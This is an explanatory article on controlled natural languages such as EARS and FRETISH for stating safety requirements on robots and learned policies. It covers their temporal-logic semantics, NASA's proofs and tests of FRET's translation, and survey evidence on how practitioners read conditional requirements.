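# Controlled natural languages for stating safety requirements on learned policies

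## What a controlled natural language is and how its sentences come to constrain a policy

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a human language, with a fixed grammar and often a limited vocabulary. It is designed to give each sentence few possible readings, ideally one. Some have an exact translation into logic, which lets a computer check a system's behaviour against an English sentence. Engineers have long used controlled languages for technical manuals, business rules and aircraft requirements. More recently, researchers have tried them on systems whose behaviour is learned rather than programmed, such as robot controllers and language models that carry out tasks for users. The people who know what such a system must never do are often nurses, warehouse workers or office staff, and very few of them read logic. Restricted English might help them state their constraints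 correctly, but it might also lead them to believe they have done so when they haven't.

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) lists 100 controlled natural languages based on English, the earliest widely known of which dates from 1930, and gives a definition broad enough to cover nearly all of them. Such a language must be deliberately constructed from one natural language. It must restrict that language's words, grammar or meanings, but stay close enough to it that ordinary speakers understand most of it intuitively. Basic English, with its 850 root words and 18 verbs, meets this definition. The definition excludes Esperanto, which has no single parent language, and propositional logic, which people cannot read without being taught.

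Kuhn sorts languages into five classes of precision, according to how far the text alone fixes the meaning. Ordinary English is in class 1. Class 2 languages are less ambiguous, but machines still can't interpret them reliably. Machines can interpret class 3 languages reliably with the help of background knowledge, heuristics or questions to the user. A class 4 language has a formal grammar and a deterministic translation from sentences into logic. In class 5, every text has exactly one meaning, and its consequences are also fixed. CNL-P, a controlled language for writing prompts to language models, is in class 3 according to its designers (*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, 2025). Kuhn deliberately leaves out how words connect to things in the world because that question affects every language, but it is a large part of the problem for a robot in a corridor.

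### EARS: fixed clauses, free words

The loosest language considered here is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed it for aircraft engine controllers and published it in 2009. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, had in mind authors who rarely want formality, long training or a software tool. Every EARS requirement puts its clauses in the same order: optional preconditions, an optional trigger, the system's name, the word "shall", and the response. That gives five templates, which a delivery robot in a hospital can illustrate:

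- Ubiquitous, for what always applies: The [system] shall [response]. "The robot shall keep its speed below one metre per second."
- Event-driven: When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]. "When a person comes near, the robot shall stop."
- State-driven: While [state], the [system] shall [response]. "While its lid is open, the robot shall stand still."
- Unwanted behaviour: If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]. "If the camera fails, then the robot shall sound its horn."
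- Optional feature: Where [feature is included], the [system] shall [response]. "Where the robot has an arm, the robot shall fold the arm before moving."

Requirement writers can combine the keywords. Mavin and colleagues, for example, give two rules for thrust reversers, the devices that slow an aircraft after landing: on the ground, a command for reverse thrust must enable them, and in flight the same command must not. The choice between "when" and "if" is less strict. Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Requirements Engineering and Testing Utilizing EARS Notation*, reserve "if" for faults and other undesirable scenarios, but Mavin and colleagues concede that the line between wanted and unwanted behaviour depends on viewpoint. The two templates have the same logical form, and the keyword marks the distinction for human readers.

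The slots in EARS templates hold ordinary English, and the templates have no built-in translation into logic, so EARS is at about class 2 by Kuhn's criteria. "When a person comes near, the robot shall stop" doesn't specify how soon the robot must stop or how long it must stay stopped. Mavin and colleagues explain in prose that the clause order means the system must respond if and only if the preconditions and trigger hold. By that definition, the robot doesn't have to stop when the corridor is empty but still may, although a reader could take "only if" to forbid it.

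### Traces and temporal logic

Stricter languages settle such questions about time by translating each sentence into a logic. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites several surveys in which LTL is the predominant logic for robot requirements.

LTL describes traces, which are sequences of states, one for each moment of a system's run. Each state records which atomic propositions are true at that moment. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement, such as *near* for "a person is near" or *still* for "the robot is standing still". If someone approaches, the robot stops and the person then walks off, the trace begins {near}, {near, still}, {still}. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) writes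 $\pi, i \models \psi$ to mean that formula $\psi$ is true of trace $\pi$ at moment $i$. LTL formulas mostly use four operators. In the traces below, the last state repeats forever, { } is a state where no proposition is true, and *clear* means "the path is clear".

| Operator | True at moment $i$ when | Holds at the start of | Fails at the start of |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, $G\,still$ | *still* is true at every moment $j \ge i$ | {still}, {still}, {still} | {still}, {still}, { } |
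| eventually, $F\,docked$ | *docked* is true at some moment $j \ge i$ | { }, { }, {docked} | { }, { }, { } |
| next, $X\,still$ | *still* is true at moment $i+1$ | {near}, {still} | {near}, {near} |
| until, $still\;U\;clear$ | *clear* is true at some $j \ge i$, and *still* at every moment from $i$ up to but not including $j$ | {still}, {still}, {clear} | {still}, { }, {clear} |

These operators differ slightly from the English words that name them. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so a robot already at its dock satisfies $F\,docked$. "Until" differs more from ordinary usage, because $still\;U\;clear$ requires *clear* to come true at some point. If a nurse tells the robot to stay still until the path is clear, and the path never clears, most people would say that a robot that stays still forever has obeyed, but the formula is false of this run. Logicians therefore also use an operator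 called weak until, written $W$, which drops that requirement. The formula $still\;W\;clear$ is short for $(G\,still) \lor (still\;U\;clear)$.

### Languages with an exact translation

LTL formulas soon become hard to write by hand. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that, once called to a floor, may reach that floor at most twice before opening its doors there. Stating this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators. To make such requirements easier to write, the paper provides a catalogue of property specification patterns, each with a name, a statement of intent and a ready formula. Someone writing a requirement picks a pattern for what must happen and a scope for the part of the run in which it must happen, then fills in the propositions.

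Occurrence patterns concern whether something happens. Absence means that P never occurs in the scope, universality that P holds throughout, existence that P occurs, and bounded existence that it occurs a limited number of times. Order patterns relate events to one another. Precedence allows P only if S has come first, response requires S to follow whenever P occurs, and chain versions of both handle sequences. The scope can be the whole run, the part before R, the part after Q, the part between Q and R, or the part after Q until R. The lift rule is bounded existence between the call and the opening of the doors. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted a pattern. The specifications came mostly from verification researchers and their students, so the figure shows that specialists' constraints are repetitive, but a ward's staff might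 want other things.

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the formula for each combination of pattern and scope. Absence of P over a whole run is $G\,\neg P$, and "S responds to P" is $G(P \to F\,S)$. *Property Specification Scopes*, a companion page, explains that a rule counts as true if the events that mark out its scope never occur. The rule "between an alarm and the reset, the arm does not move" therefore allows the arm to move after an alarm if nobody ever presses reset. Whoever wrote the rule probably wanted "after an alarm until the reset", which stays in force even if the reset never comes.

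FRETISH, the input language of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), fixes the form of the whole sentence. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* how the tool splits each sentence into fields and generates formulas from them. A FRETISH rule for the hospital could be "in ward_mode Robot shall always satisfy slow". Unlike an EARS sentence, this has an exact temporal meaning, but it reads a little less like English. The extended grammar in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) has seven fields, one of them for probabilities. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies FRET to a robot that helps people dress.

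Attempto Controlled English (ACE) goes furthest in regulating ordinary words. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2008), in *Attempto controlled english for knowledge representation*, describe it as a formal language that may look completely natural. It translates automatically into first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". Its rules determine what articles, pronouns and commas mean and where each phrase attaches. Under Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, "A cat is an animal" means that some cat is an animal, because "a" always means "there is a". A rule that begins "A robot avoids a patient" would therefore be about some robot and some patient. To cover all robots and all patients, the author has to write "Every robot avoids every patient".

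### Safety and liveness

Logicians distinguish safety constraints on traces from liveness constraints, and a safety requirement in the everyday sense can be either kind. A safety constraint requires that something bad never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a point after which no continuation can satisfy the constraint. A liveness constraint requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of a run can break it, since the good thing might still happen later. Over a whole run, absence is a safety constraint, while existence and response are liveness constraints.

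The division between safety and liveness matters when monitoring a running system. Czepa and colleagues distinguish four run-time verdicts: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. The rule $G(near \to F\,still)$, "whenever a person is near, the robot eventually stops", is formally a liveness constraint, although a nurse would call it a safety rule. A monitor could watch the robot pass patients all afternoon without stopping and never record a permanent violation. Adding "within one second" makes the rule stricter and also turns it into a safety constraint, because a missed deadline is a permanent violation.

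### From what someone means to what a policy does

A policy is a rule for choosing a system's next action from what it has observed so far, and a learned policy is one that training produced. In a reinforcement-learning controller, the policy is typically a neural network. During training, the controller tries out actions, and the network is adjusted to increase the numerical reward they earn. In a language-model agent, the policy is a model that takes its instructions and the results of its earlier steps as input and outputs the next message or command. Neither kind of policy contains a line of code for "stop near people" that an engineer could inspect, so a stated constraint has to act on the policy in some other way, such as through a penalty during training, a filter that blocks actions at run time, or text in the agent's instructions.

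Between a person's wish and the robot's conduct there is a chain of five links, and an error can enter at each:

1. What the stakeholder means: a nurse wants the robot to stay still whenever it could hit someone, and has not thought about a robot parked in a fire exit.
2. The sentence: the nurse writes "When a person comes near, the robot shall stop", which leaves out that the robot must stay stopped.
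3. The formula: a FRETISH version without a timing word gets the default, "eventually", so a stop an hour later complies.
4. The signals: the software sets *near* to true when a scanner picks up legs within a metre, and it misses a patient lying on the floor.
5. The policy's behaviour: training penalised every violation, but no wheelchairs appeared in training, and the controller drives on when it meets one.

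Some agents take the sentence directly as an instruction, so the model's interpretation of the English replaces translation into a formula.

A controlled language affects the sentence and the formula but does not improve the scanner. In the projects for which NASA built FRET, the link between requirements and signals was fairly direct. Giannakopoulou and colleagues have the user associate each variable in a requirement with a signal in the software model, and "autopilot engaged" plausibly has an obvious counterpart there. "A person is near" has no counterpart until someone builds a detector, which is often a trained network with errors of its own. The outcome alone is also poor evidence of whether a rule is good, since a robot can hit someone under a good rule or go a month on the ward without incident under a bad one.

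### The case for restricted English and the case against it

Controlled natural languages are attractive because people and machines can use the same text. A ward manager can read "While its lid is open, the robot shall stand still" and object to it, but is unlikely to do the same with $G(open \to still)$. A parser can turn a suitably strict version of the sentence into that formula every time. Mavin and colleagues add that other notations require training and a translation from the original wording, which can introduce new errors. *Events in Property Patterns* goes further and asserts that patterns let non-experts read and write formal specifications for realistic systems.

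A sentence in restricted English can mislead readers because it looks like something they already understand. People who cannot read a formula know that they cannot, but they will give "between", "until" or "a patient" its everyday meaning, and nothing on the page warns them that the language's designers chose another. Attempto's rules note that a sentence with one meaning in ACE can have many in full English. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that even software developers on a NASA mission, with the makers of the FRETISH tool on hand, needed help at first with the finer points of the language, though they soon became effective because their requirements fell into recurring patterns.

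Specialists also translate the same kind of rule into different formulas. Czepa and colleagues use the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", and give $\neg activity_2\;U\;activity_1$ as a correct formula for it. Specification Patterns instead translates precedence with the weak until. The two formulas differ on a run in which neither activity ever happens, which violates the first and satisfies the second. The second seems closer to the English, since a robot that must not move unless a nurse has closed its lid does nothing wrong if it never moves and the lid is never closed. The 1999 version by Dwyer and colleagues also accepts that run, but it rejects one in which the two events first occur at the same moment, which both of the other formulas allow.

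FRET's designers expect misreadings, so their tool shows users a plain-English explanation and a diagram next to each formula. It also provides a simulator in which users can change a trace and see whether the requirement still holds.

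## How a FRETISH sentence becomes a formula, and what the proofs guarantee

Suppose a hospital ward has a robot arm that passes cups and trays to patients, and the ward's rule is that when a person is near, the arm must stop within 2 ticks, where a tick is one step of the trace. This rule has at least two readings. The arm must stop either within 2 ticks of each time somebody arrives, or within 2 ticks of every tick at which somebody is near. Engineers' requirements have the same ambiguity. One Lockheed Martin requirement is that an autopilot change state "when the sensor data is not good", and Mavridou, in *Let's speak FRETish*, a set of NASA slides, asks about such rules: "Every time these conditions hold or only when they become true?"

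FRETISH has a keyword for each reading:

- "upon near Arm shall within 2 ticks satisfy stopped" creates a duty when *near* turns from false to true, or if it is already true at the start.
- "whenever near Arm shall within 2 ticks satisfy stopped" creates a duty at every tick at which *near* is true.

In FRETISH, "when", "where" and "if" are synonyms of "upon", so someone who writes the rule as they would say it, with "when", gets the weaker first reading. The second keyword was added in the probabilistic extension of December 2025. Before that, every FRETISH condition triggered only when it became true.

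### The seven fields

FRET splits a sentence into seven fields. The choices below come from the grammar in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*.

| Field | What it settles | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The part of the run in which the rule is in force | The whole run (default); before, after, in or not in a mode; only before, only after or only in a mode |
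| Condition | What triggers the duty | None; "upon" and its synonyms; "whenever" |
| Component (compulsory) | Which part of the system has the duty | Any name |
| Shall (compulsory) | That the sentence is a requirement | "shall" |
| Probability | How likely the response must be to meet its timing | None; an upper or lower bound |
| Timing | When the response must hold, counted from the trigger | Immediately, next, always, never, eventually (default), within N, for N, after N, until, before |
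| Response (compulsory) | What must be true | "satisfy" and a true-or-false expression |

The component's name has no effect on the formula. The other choices have exact definitions, several of which differ noticeably from ordinary usage. "Within 2 ticks" covers three ticks: the tick of the trigger and the two after it. "After 2 ticks" means the response must be false for those three ticks and true at the next one. If a nurse writes "upon near Arm shall after 2 ticks satisfy stopped", hoping to give the arm a moment to brake, the rule forbids the arm from stopping any earlier.

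A FRETISH scope can mean something different from what its wording suggests. Under the definitions in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022), "Only in ward_mode Robot shall always satisfy slow" requires the robot to be not slow at some point in each stretch outside ward mode. It requires nothing on the ward, although it sounds like an order to go slowly there. The same paper explains "after" a mode in prose as strictly after the last point in which the mode holds, but its formal definition starts the scope at the end of the mode's first interval. Under the formal definition, a robot that visits the ward twice is already "after ward_mode" during its second visit.

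FRETISH's "until" is closer to the English word than LTL's is because, like weak until, it doesn't require the stop condition to occur.

### From the fields to a formula

FRET's designers use the term "template key" for the types of a sentence's fields, without the particular names in them. The key of the "upon" sentence is [null, regular, within], which means no scope, a condition that triggers on becoming true, and a "within" timing. The key of the "whenever" sentence has "holding" in place of "regular". Before the 2025 extension there were 160 keys, from eight scopes, two options for the condition (absent or present) and ten timings. There are now 560.

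FRET computes the formulas for all the keys in advance and stores them. When a user types a sentence, a parser finds its key, and FRET fetches the stored formula and fills in the names the user typed, as Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe. This process involves no language model or guesswork, so the same sentence always yields the same formula.

The team did not write the stored formulas one by one either. An algorithm builds each from pieces that correspond to the fields. For the arm, it goes roughly like this:

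1. The timing "within 2 ticks" turns the response into $F_{\le 2}\,stopped$, which is true at a tick if *stopped* is true at that tick or at one of the next two.
2. The condition determines where this piece must hold. "Whenever" puts it after every tick at which *near* is true. "Upon" puts it after every change of *near* from false to true, and a second clause covers a person who is already near at the first tick.
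3. The scope determines which stretches of the run the result applies to. Here it is the whole run, so nothing changes.

The "upon" sentence becomes

$$G\big((\neg near \land X\,near) \to X\,F_{\le 2}\,stopped\big) \;\land\; \big(near \to F_{\le 2}\,stopped\big)$$

and the "whenever" sentence becomes

$$G\big(near \to F_{\le 2}\,stopped\big)$$

These are future-time formulas, which look forward from the first tick. FRET also produces past-time formulas, which look back from the last one. A monitor on a running robot needs this second kind, because at tick 3 it knows ticks 0 to 3 and nothing else. Past-time logic replaces next, eventually and always with $Y$ (at the previous tick), $O$ (at least once so far) and $H$ (at every tick so far). With the whole run as scope, the past-time formula that Conrad and colleagues give for "within" simplifies for the "upon" sentence to

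$$H\big(Y^2(near \land \neg Y\,near \land \neg stopped) \to O_{\le 1}\,stopped\big)$$

The formula means that if a person arrived two ticks ago while the arm was moving, the arm has stopped at this tick or the last one.

The construction is longer when the scope isn't the whole run. Mavridou gives the example "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". The algorithm begins with a general pattern for any scope with a start and an end, which requires that whenever the scope has just ended, some base formula held at every tick back to the start. It substitutes "the mode becomes true" for the start, "the mode becomes false" for the end and, because the timing is "always", the bare response for the base formula. A simplifier reduces the result to $H(mode \to response)$, and the algorithm inserts the user's names last. Most scoped formulas don't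 simplify this much. A published requirement for detecting obstacles on a runway during automatic take-off takes one line in FRETISH and several lines of nested operators as a formula.

### The same run under both formulas

Suppose a person stays near from tick 1 to tick 6. The arm stops only at ticks 2 and 3 in run A, and only at ticks 3 and 6 in run B.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
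|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Arm stopped, run A | | | yes | yes | | | | | |
| Arm stopped, run B | | | | yes | | | yes | | |

Run A satisfies the "upon" formula because *near* becomes true only once, at tick 1, and the arm stops at tick 2, within the window of ticks 1 to 3. The rule then requires nothing more, however long the person stays. If a second person joins the first, the arm doesn't have to stop again, because *near* was already true.

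The same run violates the "whenever" formula. Ticks 1, 2 and 3 each have a stop in their windows, but tick 4 does not, because no stop occurs at tick 4, 5 or 6. A monitor could report the violation at tick 6.

Run B shows that "whenever" is not the keyword the ward wanted. The run satisfies the "whenever" formula because every three consecutive ticks that begin with the person near include either tick 3 or tick 6, yet the arm moves at ticks 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the person stayed all afternoon, the arm could keep moving for two ticks in every three.

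Both sentences are unambiguous, but neither requires the arm to stay stopped while the person is near. The FRETISH sentence "Whenever near Arm shall immediately satisfy stopped" does require this, but it leaves no time for braking. It is probably better to keep the "upon" sentence and add a second one: "upon near & stopped Arm shall until !near satisfy stopped". The second sentence requires the arm, once it has stopped beside somebody, to remain stopped until nobody is near, and both runs in the table violate it. But an author will add this sentence only after noticing that it is missing.

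### How NASA checked the translation

A user who can't read the formula has to trust FRET to have produced the right one. The FRET team first tried to justify that trust by testing. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe four modules. The first generates traces, and the second uses the definition of FRETISH to determine whether a given template should be true of a trace. The third evaluates the generated formula on the same trace and compares the two answers. The fourth compares the past-time and future-time formulas with each other. The tests caught errors that specialists in temporal logic had missed. In an early past-time formula for "within", a second trigger restarted the clock, so a person who stepped away from the arm and came back would have replaced its original deadline with a later one.

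Tests can't cover every trace, and in 2022 Conrad and colleagues replaced part of the testing with a proof. They first gave FRETISH a mathematical semantics, in which the meaning of a requirement $r$ is the set $\mathcal{F}[r]$ of all traces that comply with it. Each field has its own definition in terms of intervals of ticks. They then proved that for every requirement $r$ and every finite trace $\rho$,

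$$\rho \in \mathcal{F}[r] \iff \rho \models \Phi(r)$$

where $\Phi(r)$ is the past-time formula that FRET's algorithm generates. A trace complies with the requirement exactly when it satisfies the formula. PVS, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified every step.

The proof has the same modular structure as the algorithm. It shows that the timings are correct within an arbitrary interval and then that each scope picks out the right intervals. This avoids proving 160 equivalences separately, and a new timing or scope needs just one new lemma. The work also exposed two slips in the published description of the algorithm, one about a mode that never occurs and the other about a mode that holds from the first tick. FRET's code already handled both cases correctly.

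This is strong evidence, and much stronger than most translation tools can offer. It has four limits:

- The theorem begins with the fields, so the parser that splits the typed sentence into fields is outside it.
- It covers past-time formulas on finite traces. Conrad and colleagues left the future-time formulas for later work, and until then their agreement with the past-time ones rested on checks at specified trace lengths.
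- The new semantics is meant to match the diagrams by which FRET's designers had first defined the language. The evidence for that match is 10,000 test cases, not a proof.
- It predates "whenever".

The last of these matters less for the arm than it seems to, because the requirement can be restated with "upon". "Upon near & !stopped Arm shall within 2 ticks satisfy stopped" is true of exactly the same traces as the "whenever" sentence, since its condition becomes true again each time the arm starts to move beside somebody. The proof covers this version, although few people would think to write it.

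### Adding a probability

No camera detects every person, so a rule that demands a stop every single time may be one that no real arm can meet. This is the main reason for the 2025 extension, which its designers aimed at systems with learned components. An author can now write "whenever near Arm shall with probability > 0.99 within 2 ticks satisfy stopped". FRET translates this into PCTL\*, a temporal logic with an operator $P$ for the probability that the rest of the run satisfies a formula:

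$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\big(near \to P_{>0.99}[\,F_{\le 2}\,stopped\,]\big)\big]$$

The designers considered three positions for the probability field and chose the one just before the timing, where the bound applies each time the condition holds. A field directly before the response would have applied to a statement about a single state, whose probability is always 0 or 1. A field at the front of the sentence would have applied to the whole rule, which can let an unsafe arm pass. Suppose a person comes near in only one run out of 200, and the arm never stops for anyone. The whole rule is still true in 99.5% of runs, because nobody comes near in those, so the arm passes. With the field just before the timing, the arm fails because it doesn't stop when someone comes near.

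A bound on each occasion is still easy to misread as a bound on all occasions together. With an "upon" condition, an arm that stops in time for 99.1% of arrivals meets a bound of 0.99, but over 100 independent arrivals it has about a 60% chance of failing to stop in time at least once.

The assurance for the extension is weaker than for the older language. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* proves that the algorithm always finishes and returns a grammatically well-formed formula, but such a formula can still have the wrong meaning. To check the meaning, the designers relied on tests with more than 7,000 small random models, comparing the verdict they expected on each with the verdict from PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic formulas. The tests found errors. In one early version, a rule with the scope "in ward mode" would have imposed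 nothing on a robot that entered ward mode and never left it.

The designers also tried to express 391 published and industrial requirements in the extended language and succeeded with 334, or about 85%. Most of the failures came from limits of the older FRETISH, which can't, for example, express a time window that starts later than now, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The 391 exclude requirements about costs or long-run averages, which PCTL\* can't express either.

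PRISM evaluates such a formula on a model that lists the system's states and the probability of each transition. For a learned policy, someone has to estimate those probabilities, including how often the detector misses a person, and the verdict may be wrong if the estimates are inaccurate.

### What a computer can check once the meaning is exact

With exact formulas, a computer can check the requirements for faults before anyone trains or builds anything. The simplest check is for consistency, which means that at least one trace satisfies every requirement in the set. The project page for NASA's *FRET* lists consistency checking as a built-in feature.

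Consistency is a weak guarantee, because the trace that satisfies every requirement may depend on favourable inputs. Realisability is stricter, requiring that some system could satisfy all the requirements for every sequence of inputs that the stated assumptions allow. Mavridou gives an example from the Lockheed Martin autopilot. One requirement sends it from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Another sends it from the same state to normal operation when the system has support and the sensor data is good. Many traces satisfy both requirements, so they are consistent. But all those conditions can be true at once, and then the autopilot would have to be in two states, so the requirements are not realisable.

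The ward could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the arm must stand still whenever a person is near, and someone adds "whenever cup_tipping Arm shall immediately satisfy !stopped" so that the arm will move to level a hot drink. The two rules are consistent but not realisable, because a cup can tip while a person is near, and then no policy can obey both. This is useful to know before training a controller, since penalising each violation would only determine which rule the controller learns to break in that situation.

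The result depends on the assumptions as well as the rules. An engineer could make the set realisable by assuming that cups never tip near people, but this would not change what happens on the ward. The check can be slow for large sets, so FRET splits a set into groups of requirements that share variables and checks each group separately. In one of Mavridou's examples, 12 requirements fall into 6 groups.

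Exact semantics also makes it possible to detect vacuous satisfaction, where a system satisfies a rule only because the rule's condition never occurs. Under Conrad and colleagues' definition, a requirement with no trigger holds trivially, so an arm with a dead scanner, for which *near* is never true, satisfies both of the sentences this section began with. A checker can test whether *near* ever becomes true in the model or in a set of recorded runs. If it never does, a report of "no violations in 10,000 runs" is little evidence that the arm would comply when *near* is true.

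Under the same definitions, a requirement to act "within 2 ticks" also lapses if its scope ends before the deadline. For example, if the rule applies "in ward mode" and the arm leaves ward mode one tick after a person arrives, the arm never has to stop for that person.

### Where the proofs stop

The proofs and tests described so far cover only the translation from sentence to formula. No proof about FRETISH could show that a sentence expresses what its author meant, because that meaning isn't written down anywhere and so can't be part of a theorem.

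This problem arose in the case study for the probabilistic extension, which translated 21 requirements that the aerospace company RTX supplied for an aircraft's sensing system. FRETISH could express all of them, but confirming that the formulas matched what the engineers meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, with a partner who had expertise in formal logic. The partner found the learning period short, but added that modes and conditions (the field that separates "upon" from "whenever") require an understanding of the semantics beyond a novice's intuition.

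In the published table of these requirements, the English version of one rule requires detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", but the FRETISH version has "> 0.9999". This is presumably a typo in the English. FRET's formula faithfully translates the FRETISH, and it would have done so even if the typo had been in the FRETISH.

The "whenever" rule for the arm would pass every check in this section, but the arm could still spend two-thirds of its time moving beside a patient. The rule is consistent and realisable, people do come near the arm, and the formula matches the sentence.

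## How much ambiguity templates remove, from text comparisons and surveys

FRETISH translates every sentence into a formula, but most requirement templates do not. Their designers claim only that readers should disagree less about a sentence that fits the template than about free English. Researchers have tested this by scoring the text of requirements with and without templates, and by asking people what requirements mean. Templates do well on the text scores but less well in the surveys, mostly because they keep the words "if" and "when", which readers interpret differently.

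### Which kinds of ambiguity a grammar can remove

A fixed grammar affects some kinds of ambiguity much more than others. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a benchmark for code-writing language models, sorts its 5,216 ambiguous requirements into four types: lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague. For rules about behaviour over time, it helps to add reference and timing as separate types. All the examples below fit an EARS template unchanged.

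| Kind | Example | Possible readings | In EARS | In FRETISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "The robot shall clear the bed." | Take everything off it, or pass without touching it | Remains | Remains in the names of variables |
| Sentence structure | "The robot shall stop for patients and visitors with walking frames." | All patients, or only those with frames | Remains inside a slot | Gone, because the response is a logical expression |
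| Reference | "When the arm lifts a cup off a tray, the arm shall keep it level." | The cup or the tray | Remains inside a slot | Gone, because names replace pronouns |
| Timing and logic | "When a person comes near, the robot shall stop." | At once or later; only then, or at other times too | Remains | Gone, though the author may choose the wrong option |
| Vague quantities | "When a person comes near, the robot shall promptly stop." | No definite limit | Remains | Gone from the timing, but can remain in names |

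EARS removes some structural ambiguity. In "the robot shall sound its horn and stop when a person comes near", the last clause could apply to both actions or only to stopping. EARS puts that clause first, where it plainly applies to both. The template also requires the author to name the system that must act.

Vagueness differs from the other kinds of ambiguity because a word like "promptly" has one meaning with no definite boundary, rather than two competing meanings. FRETISH has no "promptly" among its timings, so the author has to pick a number, and colleagues can object to a poor choice. But a FRETISH variable called *near* is as vague as the English word until somebody defines it in metres.

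*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found that 83% had no method for controlling the words that writers put into the slots. The other 23 studies used an ontology, a model of the domain or a data dictionary, which is a list of permitted terms with their definitions. A dictionary for the ward could define "near" once, as within a metre and a half of the robot's base, and every rule would then use that definition. Darif and colleagues expect such vocabularies to reduce errors considerably, but add that building one takes time and expertise that a small project may not be able to justify. They also found that most of the approaches had either no validation or only worked examples, and that only 21 studies reported any use in industry.

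### How 104 practitioners read conditional sentences

The best evidence on timing and logic comes from the survey in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021). In February 2021, 104 people who write, check or implement requirements in industry completed its questionnaire on 12 conditional sentences. About 94% worked in Germany, and about 94% were not native English speakers. About 31% had more than ten years of experience with requirements, and 18% had less than one.

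The sentences came in three sets of four, each with one sentence using "if", one using "when", one using "while" and one using "after". The first set came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, which everyone could be expected to understand. The second came from NASA and European Space Agency documents, which few participants would know much about. The third repeated the car-door sentences with abstract names for the events, as in "if event A and event B, then event C".

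For every sentence, participants answered two multiple-choice questions, where F is the condition and G is what follows:

- F does not occur. What happens? Either G does not occur, or the statement doesn't define what happens. A third option, that G occurs anyway, served to catch careless readers.
- When does G occur? At the same time as F, immediately after F, at some indefinite point after F, or the order doesn't matter.

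The first question tests whether respondents read a condition as only sufficient or also necessary. If it is only sufficient, the sentence is a one-way implication, $F \to G$, and does not specify what happens without F. If it is also necessary, G must not happen without F. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% treated the condition as only sufficient, 46.9% treated it as also necessary, and 2.1% chose the careless option. Answers were similarly split for all four words. Only one sentence, an "if" sentence, came near consensus, with 80% reading the condition as only sufficient. Experience had no detectable effect on the answers.

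The answers about timing were just as scattered overall: 29.8% for the same time, 20.1% for immediately after, 37.1% for some indefinite later point, and 13% for order being irrelevant. Agreement depended on the word used. Most participants read "while" as simultaneous, with 84 of the 104 choosing "at the same time" for one sentence and 73 for another. Almost nobody read "after" as simultaneous, but participants disagreed on whether it meant immediately or eventually. "If" and "when" produced the most disagreement. For one "when" sentence, 34 participants chose the same time, 43 immediately after, and 19 some later point.

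Fischbach and colleagues also looked at both answers together, since a formula needs both. More than half of the participants chose the same combination on only two of the 12 sentences, and the larger majority was 56 out of 104.

Knowing the system did not make participants agree more, but it did change how they interpreted the sentences. For the car door, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary, while in the other two sets a small majority treated it as only sufficient. The effect on timing was larger. For the "after" sentence about the car door, 67 participants said the response comes immediately. When abstract names replaced the event names, 83 said it comes at some indefinite later point. The grammar was the same in both, so the difference must come from what people know about car doors.

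This is a problem if ward staff write the rules and engineers formalise them. A nurse will probably have a prompt response in mind without writing it down. An engineer who doesn't know the ward has only the sentence to work from, and may formalise it with "eventually". The survey didn't test such pairs, so this is an extrapolation.

The survey has weaknesses too. Its participants came through the researchers' contacts and their contacts' contacts, and each of the four words appeared in only three sentences. "Not defined in the statement" is an answer about wording, so someone could choose it and still expect a car door to stay closed without a request to open. Disagreement about what a system should do may therefore be smaller than the even split suggests.

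### What follows for templates built on "if", "when" and "while"

The designers of EARS define its conditions as "if and only if", but the definition appears in the article that explains the templates, not in the requirements themselves. Fischbach and colleagues object that the designers of a method can't decide how readers will understand a word. Their figures suggest that about half of readers wouldn't assume the EARS definition. However, the participants had received no instruction in EARS, and a team that agrees on the definition and remembers it could do better.

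How much the disagreement matters depends on the required response. With "When a person comes near, the robot shall stop", the main danger is a robot that doesn't stop, which both readings forbid. With "When a nurse enters the code, the drug cabinet shall unlock", the safety requirement is that the cabinet stays locked otherwise, which the sentence leaves out. If an engineer formalises this sentence as a one-way implication and trains a controller with a penalty for each violation, a controller that keeps the cabinet unlocked all day never incurs the penalty. If the controller's reward also depends on how quickly nurses get their drugs, training will favour that behaviour.

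Fischbach and colleagues mainly advise requirements authors to write down the negative case. In EARS this could be "While no valid code is active, the drug cabinet shall stay locked", although somebody still has to decide how long a code remains active. They also want tools to show authors the negative case and ask whether they meant it.

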